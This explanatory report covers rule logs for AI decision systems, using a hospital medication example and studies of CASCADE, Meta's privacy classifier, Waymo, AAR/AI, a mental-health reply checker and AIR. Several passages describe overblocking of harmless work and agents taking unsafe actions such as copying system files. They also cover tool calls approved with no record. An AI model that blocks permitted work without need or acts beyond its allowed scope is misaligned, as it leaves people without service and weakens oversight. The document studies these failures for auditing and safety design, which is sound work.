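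Physicians may respond better to alerts that are fewer and more useful. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested MedGuard, a learned system that flags drugs with no matching diagnosis in the patient's record. It raised an alert on only 2.28% of prescriptions and suggested a diagnosis that would explain the drug. Physicians accepted a suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. In many cases, the drug was appropriate and the physician only had to add the missing diagnosis, so the alert briefly delayed the prescription instead of preventing it.

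Acceptance of MedGuard's suggestions fell from 72% to 51% during the year. The number of physicians using it rose from 17 to 44 over the same period, so the decline may reflect the new users as well as fatigue. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the suggestions helped.

A harder stop can prevent careless approval, but it takes more of people's time and can delay care that a patient needs. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that required doctors to phone the laboratory before repeating certain tests. They did so for only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that was close to a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in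 treatment.

A review queue can fall behind even when every reviewer is careful. If a program refers 25 orders an hour and the pharmacists can review 20, then 40 orders are waiting after eight hours, and the next one waits two hours. Software can refer a much larger share of cases than in this example; the CASCADE gateway's referral rate was 68.5%. The designer has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers in time, just as when a classifier fails to respond.

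Referrals may also arrive together when they share a cause. In December 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars stopping in place or pulling over, with some blocking intersections. Waymo suspended service citywide until Sunday evening.

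## What a rule log has to record

A *rule log* is a file in which a program records each decision it makes about a case, in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the decision. When a doctor corrects an out-of-date medication list and resubmits a withheld order, the hospital's program decides on the same order twice. If it stores only the second decision, nobody can later find out that a rule delayed the order, or why.

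This is a complete entry for the sample order. The classifier scored the order at 0.04, and a rule withheld it because the patient takes drug A. The example now has three more rules.

```
entry             88214
previous entry    hash 5d07...e1
time              2026-11-12 09:14:07
case              order 48213, attempt 1
input             hash 9f2c...a4 (full text in pharmacy archive)

classifier        risk model 3.2
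score             0.04
threshold         0.50
verdict           permit

facts read        value      source              last updated
  drug ordered    B          order form          today 09:14
  current drugs   A          dispensing record   today 06:00
  allergies       none       patient chart       3 March
  kidney function missing    laboratory system   -
  age             83         patient chart       3 March

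rules             version 27
  R12  withhold B if the patient takes A         matched
  R15  withhold any drug on the allergy list     not matched
  R21  withhold B if kidney function is low      could not run
  R30  withhold B if the patient is over 80      matched (record only)

precedence        strictest outcome wins
final outcome     withhold
changed by        R12 (permit -> withhold)
human change      none
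```

Each field answers a question that someone may ask weeks later.

| Field | Later question |
|---|---|
| Case and attempt | Did a retry turn this veto into a delay? |
| Input or its hash | Which text did the program judge, and had it judged the same text before? |
| Classifier version | Has the hospital replaced this classifier since? |
| Score, threshold, verdict | What would have happened without the rules, or at another threshold? |
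| Facts read | Was the rule wrong, or was its information wrong? |
| Rules that matched | Which rules applied to this case? |
| Rules that did not match or could not run | Why did no rule stop a dangerous case? |
| Rule version | What was the exact wording of R12 that day? |
| Precedence | Why did one rule's outcome prevail over another's? |
| Final outcome | Did the order go through, stop or go to a person? |
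| Human change | Who overruled the program, and for what reason? |

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice different texts give different codes. A hash can therefore confirm that an archived order is the one the program judged, but nobody can rebuild the order from it.

Each fact in the log needs a source and a time because a correctly applied rule can still give the wrong result if its information is old. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, proposes a similar record for every action that a robot's model suggests. It contains the robot's observations, the suggested action, the estimated state of the surroundings, the limits in force, the evidence that the estimate is reliable, the decision and any fallback. In one example, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 meters to stop, but its view is blocked,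 so it can rely on only 0.8 meters of clear floor. If the robot uses an old map that shows an empty aisle, it wrongly passes the distance check. A log entry with only "clearance sufficient" would make this decision look correct, but one that included the map's age would reveal the mistake.

"Could not run" needs its own label because it is easy to confuse with "not matched." Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) describes a service that classifies data fields so that other software can apply the right privacy restrictions. A field named "age," for example, may hold a person's age or the lifetime of a temporary file. The service's rules run before its language model, unlike those in a rule layer, and settle about 85% of requests. The model handles the rest at roughly 400 times the computing cost.

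In one deployment, a bug caused some rules to fail silently, and their cases went to the language model. The team kept adding rules, but the share of cases settled by rules seemed to stop growing. A result without a matching rule could mean that no rule applied or that a rule had failed. Separate labels for the two would probably have exposed the bug sooner.

### Matching a case and changing its outcome

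Both R12 and R30 matched the sample order, but only R12 changed the outcome. If the classifier had scored the order at 0.7, R12 would not have changed the outcome either, because the score would already have been above the threshold. If a log lists the matching rules but not the classifier's own decision, readers cannot tell these cases apart, and a redundant rule looks useful.

A log can also make a useful rule look useless if two enforced rules match the same order and the entry names only the first. The log therefore needs to record the result of every rule, even after one has settled the outcome.

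Many systems also have steps after the rules that weaken a verdict, such as exception lists or automatic approvals, and these steps often leave no trace. For example, the scanner retire.js looks for JavaScript libraries with known security flaws. Its `--insecure` option turns off the check that its list of flaws comes from the genuine server. For a long time, its reports were the same with and without this option, so a reader could not know that the list might be forged. Versions 5.5.0 and 5.6.0 added the setting to the report files. The text on the operator's screen did not change, because whoever typed the option already knows about it.

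Langfuse, a tool for monitoring language-model applications, had a similar gap. It automatically approved some of its agent's tool calls based on a name prefix, an allowlist or a policy for the user's role. It logged none of this, so a call that a person had approved looked the same in the log as one that nobody had seen. Since version 4.18.0, each call's record has included the source of its approval, which can be a person, an authorization in the conversation or a policy.

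Both projects kept the exception and only began to record it, and Langfuse's maintainers accepted that change within nineteen minutes. Asking them to remove the automatic approvals would have meant a much longer argument. If the hospital had a step that released every withheld order from intensive care, its log would similarly need to name that step and record the outcome before and after it.

### Replay

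To *replay* a decision, a reviewer runs the stored facts and the classifier's stored verdict through the stored version of the rules. For the sample order, version 27 should again give "withhold" because of R12. If it gives "permit," something outside the record affected the original decision, such as a fault in the code or a rule edit made without a new version number. A matching result confirms that the program applied the rules as written, but not that the patient really takes A.

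Replay uses the classifier's stored verdict because a second run could give a different one. CASCADE, a security gateway that screens texts for hidden instructions to a language model, sends some of them to a small language model for review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 360 groups of identical texts that had all gone to this model. In 23 groups, the model gave different verdicts on the same text, even though its randomness setting was zero.

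Meta stores the evidence behind each classification along with the versions of the context, rules and prompt. In one review, its engineers used these records to reconstruct why a data field had received its label, without running the language model again. To change the rules, they write a new version and update the pointer that selects the version the service uses. They never edit a published version, so every old one remains available.

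Replay can also test a rule that did not exist when the entries were logged. The hospital could run a proposed rule on last month's entries and count the unsafe and safe orders it would have stopped. This works only if the entries contain the facts the new rule uses. The sample entry has no body weight, so a rule about dose per kilogram could not run on it.

### Running a rule without enforcing it

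In *record-only* mode, often called shadow mode, a rule runs on live cases and logs its result but cannot change an outcome. The hospital is testing R30 this way. The test should count only orders that would otherwise have gone through. The sample order therefore does not count for or against R30, since R12 had already stopped it.

Suppose R30 matches 300 such orders in a month, and later checks find that two of them were unsafe. Enforcing the rule would have stopped 298 safe orders to prevent two unsafe ones, so its break-even ratio is 149 overblocks per unsafe order. The hospital counts one unsafe order as equal to 20 overblocks, so it should drop or narrow the rule.

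Because orders go through during a record-only trial, the hospital can see whether the drugs that the rule would have blocked harmed patients, which it could not learn if the rule were enforced. But the two unsafe orders also go through, so a hospital should not run a month-long trial of a rule against a combination that it already knows to be fatal. The trial also does not show how doctors would respond to a block, for example by correcting the record or by ordering a worse drug.

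At Meta, a new rule must pass a test on human-labeled cases and then a period in shadow mode. A person must also approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. In one trial, a broad rule increased the share of cases settled automatically but made the service miss more of a sensitive category. The team narrowed the rule before it affected any real decision. Meta gives no counts, so it is unclear how serious the mistake would have been.

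### What the CASCADE records revealed

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their own system, CASCADE, on 5,000 texts. A rule module and a comparison with known examples each assess a text, and a policy step combines the results into one of three outcomes. They recorded every decision, then checked the records against their own description of the system and found several errors in the description.

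The records of final outcomes gave these counts for the version without the language model:

| | Permitted | Referred | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 182 | 3,269 | 28 | 3,479 |
| Harmless texts | 1,343 | 155 | 23 | 1,521 |

If a referral counts as withheld, the overblocking rate is 178/1,521, or 11.70%, and the unsafe-positive rate is 5.2%. If only an outright refusal counts, the overblocking rate falls to 1.51%, but the unsafe-positive rate rises to 99.2%. Quoting 5.2% and 1.51% together would misrepresent the system, because the two rates use different definitions of "withheld". Under either definition, CASCADE sends 68.5% of all texts to a person. A log that recorded only "flagged" or "not flagged" would not show how the rates depend on the definition or how many texts were referred.

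It would also have hidden the effect of the language model. Switching the model on moved 1,492 texts from "refer" to "withhold," including 49 harmless ones, and lowered the referral rate to 38.6%. Error rates with and without the model are identical when referrals are counted as withheld.

The log kept the model's original verdicts separate from the final outcomes, so readers could see why the model had not cleared any text. It had labelled 90 texts harmless and suggested permitting them, but a condition in the policy step rejected every suggestion. Accepting the suggestions would have prevented 57 overblocks and added 33 unsafe positives. A reader who had only the final outcomes might have concluded that the model had never labelled a text harmless. The release rules in BARBICAN, the same group's later gateway, limited its arbitrator in much the same way.

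#### Two different rule engines

CASCADE's log also records the rule module's result for every text, even when something else determined the outcome. The researchers had tested a rule engine alone and assumed that the full system contained the same one. When they compared the results text by text, they found that the engine alone had flagged 2,216 texts and the module inside the system had flagged 3,707. The two agreed on the risk score for only 1,293 of the 5,000 texts. The test script had loaded them from different files.

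This changed the explanation of how CASCADE works. The rule module inside the full system flagged more than half of the harmless texts, and the later stages mostly cleared its false alarms (750 of 801). The later stages had seemed to account for the 1,173 additional attacks that the full system caught compared with the engine alone. A hash of the rule file in every log entry would have exposed the mix-up without any comparison of results.

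A match can also have little to do with the outcome. The module flagged 3,707 texts, and the system refused 24 of them. The system refused another 27 that the module had not flagged.

#### A guard that read the wrong text

The log records a reason for each outcome. For 24 of the 51 refusals, the reason was that the combined score had reached the blocking threshold, which matches the system's description. For the other 27, the recorded reason was a score below the referral threshold, which should have led to a permit.

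The explanation was in the stored texts. CASCADE has an output guard, which looks for passwords and other secrets in the responses of the software it protects. The test contained no responses, so the program gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. Those characters included a word such as "password" or "token" in 24 of the 27 texts, and in none of the 1,525 permitted texts. The other three of the 27 contained fragments of code, and the researchers could not tell which of the guard's patterns they had matched.

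All 23 harmless texts that CASCADE refused, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password, were among these 27. The 1.51% overblocking rate therefore measures a guard applied to the wrong text, not the stages that were supposed to check the input. If the log had recorded the text each stage received, a reviewer could have seen the fault in a single entry.

#### A threshold that changed during the test

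All 24 refusals based on the score occurred among the first 48 texts. The many duplicates in the test set made it possible to check whether a text's position mattered. In 13 groups of identical texts, one text had a different outcome from the others, and that text was always among the first 48. Twelve attacks that CASCADE had refused early in the test went to a person when they came up again. Finding this pattern required only the order of the entries and a way to recognize identical texts, for which a hash would have been enough.

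The cause was in the code, where a component adjusts the thresholds for each text and behaves differently until it has processed a minimum number of texts (50 by default). Replaying an early refusal would give the wrong result unless the replay also restored the component's state at the time of the refusal.

CASCADE logged only one score, from the comparison with known examples. It did not log the combined score that it compared with its thresholds, or the thresholds themselves. Of the 1,552 texts with the recorded reason "below the referral threshold," 1,030 had a logged score at or above that threshold, so a reader cannot confirm from the log that those decisions were right.

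The researchers had to infer even the referral threshold from the recorded scores, because the code contained four possible values. Two adjustments in the program move certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold. The researchers found 158 texts at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, which suggested a threshold of 0.36, although the configuration files supplied with the code gave 0.42. The records contain no similar evidence of the blocking threshold used after the first 48 texts, so it can't be recovered from them.

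These findings concern one system in a test, and a busy production log would contain fewer convenient duplicates. But the builders had every advantage an auditor could want, and they still published two earlier versions of the study with mistakes that the later audit corrected. The documentation they released with the records stated that the output guard had never acted, although entries in the same package showed that it had.

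### Storage, privacy and tampering

An entry like the hospital's takes up perhaps two kilobytes. At 5,000 orders a day, the log would grow by less than four gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. A payment company with 50 million cases a day would add about 36 terabytes a year. It can save space by storing the text of each rule once per version and using a single character per rule in each entry for "matched," "not matched" or "could not run." It could also omit that character and work out the matches through replay, but replay shows only what the rules should have done, so a fault like the one at Meta would leave no trace in the log.

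A rule log also creates another copy of sensitive information, such as patients' drug lists. The hospital can keep the full order text in a separate archive with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, and keep only its hash in the log. This limits later investigations, since nobody could have found the word "password" in CASCADE's texts from their hashes. A plain hash also protects short inputs poorly, because someone can hash every drug name until one matches, unless the program mixes a secret key into the calculation.

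Each entry can include the hash of the previous one to make tampering visible. If someone later changes R12 from "matched" to "not matched" in entry 88214, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 88215. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Corrections and human changes should go in new entries that refer to the old one. The hashes cannot reveal events the program never logged or facts that were already wrong when logged.

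### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, the article lists the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but not the fields it must contain. It does not specifically require logs to include rule activations.

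This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of a product, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the start date as August 2, 2028.

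Two standards are meant to supply more detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standard connects the technical content of the international one to the AI Act. Developers who follow the European standard can then be legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers topics such as how to choose which events to log and which events the organization using the system needs to monitor.

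Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed both standards as under development in July in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The international standard is further along, having reached its final draft in the spring. The German standards body, DIN, already refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, although the German edition is unfinished. The European draft went out for comment only at the end of May.

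## Using the log in an after-action review

A rule log prevents nothing until people read it and act on it. One established way to do this is the *after-action review*, a structured discussion that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. It has four parts, according to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013):

1. Review what was supposed to happen.
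2. Establish what happened, from as many viewpoints as possible.
3. Determine what went right or wrong.
4. Determine how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for each change.

The guide warns leaders not to let the review become a critique, which gives only one viewpoint and discourages people from speaking openly. The same warning applies to reviews of a rule log, because a doctor who overrode an alert may know something that isn't in the log but is unlikely to volunteer it in a meeting about blame.

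### Adapting the review to AI

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for people who must decide when to rely on an AI system. In their version, one person assesses the system's decisions with the help of a facilitator. They cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies in which the original method had a moderate benefit overall.

The facilitator first explains the setting and the system's objective. For each decision, the assessor then answers four questions: what should happen, what did happen, why it happened, and what to change. The assessor answers the first question before knowing the outcome, so they can't adjust the expectation to fit the result. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions.

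The team tested the method on an AI player in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The player chose which troops to buy by predicting the next two states of the game, and a diagram showed part of its search. In the first study, 11 students assessed the player, and many said the questions kept their thinking organized. But several became certain that the player had a long-term plan. The diagram could not have shown one, because the player looked only two states ahead.

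In the second study, some of the 22 participants saw the predictions and others saw only a score for each possible action. Those who saw predictions made 48 statements that drew on the diagram, compared with 20 from the others. Participants with predictions could also check them against what happened next and find them wrong, while those with just scores could only disagree with the player's strategy.

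Neither of those studies had a comparison group without the review method. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment in which 65 people who knew strategy games but had not studied AI looked for ten bugs in the same kind of AI player. Everyone saw the same diagrams, but the 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to answer questions about what happened, why, and what to change. They had to finish one part of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

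| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues write that the AAR/AI group was "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug. That figure is an odds ratio, but the share of bugs found roughly tripled. The group also spent more time on the task, which may account for some of the gain. It still missed about three quarters of the bugs, even though the researchers had exaggerated some of them to make them easier to notice.

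Participants did better if their labels named a general kind of problem, such as "bad prediction." This is only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers should sort incidents by cause.

These experiments used diagrams of a game player's predictions rather than rule logs. They are reasonable evidence that fixed questions help people find faults in a record of decisions, but they do not show how much the questions would help a hospital.

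### Reviewing one unsafe positive

The hospital's program permits an order for drug B. Two days later the patient is bleeding, and a nurse learns that the patient also takes drug A. The reviewers pull up the log entry, shortened here:

```
case              order 50377, attempt 1
classifier        score 0.11, threshold 0.50, verdict permit

facts read        value      source              last updated
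  drug ordered    B          order form          today 14:20
  current drugs   none       dispensing record   today 06:00

rules             version 27
  R12  withhold B if the patient takes A         not matched

final outcome     permit
changed by        none
```

The program was supposed to withhold the order, and it permitted it. To find out why, the reviewers ask four questions.

1. **Did a rule exist?** Yes. R12 covers exactly this combination.
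2. **Did it read the right fact?** No. It read "none," but the patient was taking A from another pharmacy.
3. **Did it fire?** No, and given what it read, it should not have.
4. **Was it overruled?** No, because there was nothing to overrule.

The fault is in the medication list, so the hospital should connect the program to a wider prescription database or have a nurse ask patients what they take. Rewriting R12 would not fix the list.

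| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| No rule covered the danger | Write a rule and test it on past entries |
| The rule could not run | Restore the missing data, or refer such cases to a person |
| The rule read a wrong fact | Fix the source of the fact |
| The facts were right, but the rule did not match | Correct the condition, for example by adding a brand name for A |
| The rule matched, but a release rule prevailed | Narrow the release rule or change the precedence |
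| The rule matched, but a person approved the order | Find out why, and whether the alert was clear |

The reviewers could not have answered the second question from the log alone. The entry looks flawless, and only the nurse's conversation with the patient revealed that "none" was wrong. The log also doesn't mark which permitted orders were unsafe, so there would have been no review if nobody had connected the bleeding with the two drugs. A hospital can find more such cases by having pharmacists check a random sample of permitted orders.

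The log becomes much more useful once the reviewers know the cause, because they can then search it for every recent order for B with an empty medication list and call those patients before anyone else is harmed.

### What the log cannot explain

A rule activation fully explains a veto. If R12 changes "permit" to "withhold," the log records the rule's condition, the fact that met it and the resulting change. The log does not explain why the classifier gave the order a score of 0.11.

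The reviewers can add A to the patient's medication list and rerun the classifier. If the score rises to 0.60, the incomplete list caused both the classifier and the rule to fail, and fixing the list will help both. If the score stays at 0.11, the classifier misses the danger even when A is on the list. This test shows how the score depends on one input, but not what the classifier learned from its training data or which other orders it will score wrongly.

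The log contains even less information about a case on which no rule fired. If R12 did not exist, the entry would contain a low score and a list of rules about other dangers. The reviewers could conclude that the hospital needs a new rule, a lower threshold or a better classifier, but they could not tell which from the log. They could easily invent a reason for the score, much as the students in the first AAR/AI study saw a plan that the game player did not have.

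### A rule base written by clinicians

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a system whose every verdict can be recomputed from a named rule and sixteen facts. It checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalized its four rules:

- A reply to someone in crisis, or in a conversation about self-harm, must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
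- At moderate severity or above, the reply must suggest seeing a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behavior or give a numeric target, such as a calorie limit.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, extracts fifteen of the sixteen facts, such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide. Ordinary code determines the sixteenth by searching the reply for "988" or "911." The rules then permit the reply, add a line recommending professional help, or replace it with a fallback message. Each verdict comes with a list of the rules that fired and any facts the model could not determine.

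The researchers compared the system with a *model judge*, the same language model reading the rules and applying them itself. The two agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations. The judge marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognized crisis resource, it identified one in 54, so it could find the number but did not apply the rule correctly.

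The rule-based system never makes this mistake, because code searches for the number, but it was worse than the judge at deciding who was in crisis.

| | Rule-based system | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis rule, overblocks | 39 of 81 (48%) | 23 of 81 (28%) |
| Crisis rule, unsafe positives | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a sample of plainly harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
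| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The first two rows depend on the clinicians' labels, which are uncertain. The two clinicians fully agreed on only 41 of 94 messages, and the more experienced clinician's label prevailed in 52 of the other 53.

#### Tracing the cost of a revision

One clinician pointed out that "harm to self" could include self-injury without suicidal intent, and decided that such conversations should also require a crisis number. The team added this kind of self-injury to the rules as a trigger. It also narrowed the definition of acute distress and reworded the questions it put to the language model.

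On 500 new prompts designed to reveal needless refusals, the number of blocked replies rose from 30 to 80. The researchers traced the cause by recombining stored facts and rules. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies. Most of the increase came from the reworded questions, not the rules.

The new wording had led the model to leave acute distress undetermined in 56 conversations. The system replaces any undetermined fact with its more cautious value, so it treated all 56 as crises and blocked the replies. If it had treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. If it had referred every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, that person would have had to review 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious setting.

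This is the best example here of how recorded facts and rules can help, because they let the researchers find the source of a new problem without guessing. Finding the source did not fix the problem, though. The revised system left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged, and the researchers do not consider it ready for use.

Lyu and colleagues also say that being able to inspect a system does not validate it clinically. The recorded facts show what produced a verdict, but someone still has to check whether those facts are true. They add that no study has tested whether such records help an independent auditor find and correct errors.

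### Revising rules without retraining

A review can lead to new rules even if the learned model stays the same. *Feasibility and acceptability of Nenne Navi-AI* (Yoshizaki, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese app that advises parents on young children's sleep. A learned model ranks about 230 pieces of advice, such as ending naps by 3 p.m., and rules choose five from the ranking.

The team defined harmful advice as anything that could make sleep worse, such as a later bedtime. In the first version, at most 0.02% of the advice was harmful by this definition. About 96% of the advice matched what human experts had recommended, and the app gave 59% of the experts' recommendations.

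Experts then reviewed the advice for 200 children and refined the rules over four rounds of feedback, without retraining the model. The new rules add advice when the model selects too little, prevent two items from the same category from appearing together, and replace some items with better ones. For example, advice on weaning now depends on what the parent intends. Later rules stop the app from repeating the same advice in consecutive months.

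The 0.02% figure describes the app before this revision, so it is not evidence that the stricter rules reduced harm. The rate was already so low that there was little left to reduce. The revision could have raised the rate, because a rule that adds or replaces advice can introduce a mistake the model did not make. A team that changes such rules should measure harmful advice again.

### Rules generated from incidents

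*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes rules in response to incidents. When the system detects that a software agent has done something unsafe, it has the agent limit the damage, then has a language model write a rule against similar plans. One such rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

The researchers ran the same tasks three times, adding or refining rules after each incident.

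| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A few rules prevented many incidents, so each must have covered more than the case that prompted it. But because the tasks were the same in every round, the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle new kinds of incident. The researchers also found no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but they tested the hand-written rules that detect incidents, not the generated rules that block plans, so the test doesn't rule out that the agent had few incidents because it refused most of its work.

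A language model writes these rules in plain English and also decides whether a plan matches them, so they are not strictly a rule layer, as with the intensive-care guidelines. A reviewer would learn less from a log of these matches than from a log of matches for R12.

In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues had a model write the incident-detection rules too. Some rules were too narrow. For example, one covered putting a metal fork in a microwave but would miss other hazardous objects. Others were too broad, such as one that said a microwave may cause a fire. The researchers recommend that people check and correct rules written by a model.

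### Keeping the rule set under control

Reviews tend to make a rule layer stricter because a hospital will meet and perhaps add a rule after a patient bleeds, but usually does nothing after an order is needlessly delayed. After a few years, it could have hundreds of rules, many written for a single incident or for a classifier it no longer uses. Three practices can reduce these problems.

The first is a count for each rule. After pharmacists have judged the vetoes, the hospital might have these figures for one year, covering only orders that would have gone through without the rule:

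| Rule | Unsafe orders stopped | Safe orders stopped | Times it could not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| R12 | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| R18 | 1 | 64 | 12 |
| R21 | 0 | 0 | 4,100 |

R12 is clearly worth keeping, since the hospital counts one unsafe order as equal to 20 overblocks. R18 does more harm than good, so the hospital should narrow or retire it. R21 almost never ran because the laboratory data was missing, so the hospital should fix the data before judging whether the rule is useful. A count of zero can also mean that a danger is rare or that another rule stops the same orders.

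The second practice is to give each rule an expiry date, because a rule can stay in force after the error it was written for has been fixed. If R18 exists because an old classifier misread decimal points in doses, it should expire when the hospital replaces that classifier. The hospital can check whether the rule is still needed while leaving it on, because the log records the new classifier's own output for every order that R18 matches. For a combination that could kill someone, the date should only trigger a review, and the rule should stay in force until a named person decides to remove it.

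The third is a *regression test*, a saved set of cases with known correct outcomes that the hospital reruns after every change. If the set contains only past incidents, rules that fit only those incidents will pass, so it also needs variations on the incidents and safe cases that look similar. For example, one of the benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used pairs putting a fork in the microwave with the safe case of putting a potato in it.

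The test has to include the original text as well as the extracted facts. Lyu and colleagues use a program called a solver to check within seconds that each revision of their rules still has certain properties. One is that disordered eating without signs of a crisis never triggers the requirement for a crisis number. But the solver checks only the rules, so it could not detect that the reworded questions had changed the extracted facts. They found the extra blocked replies only by running the whole system on the 500 prompts.
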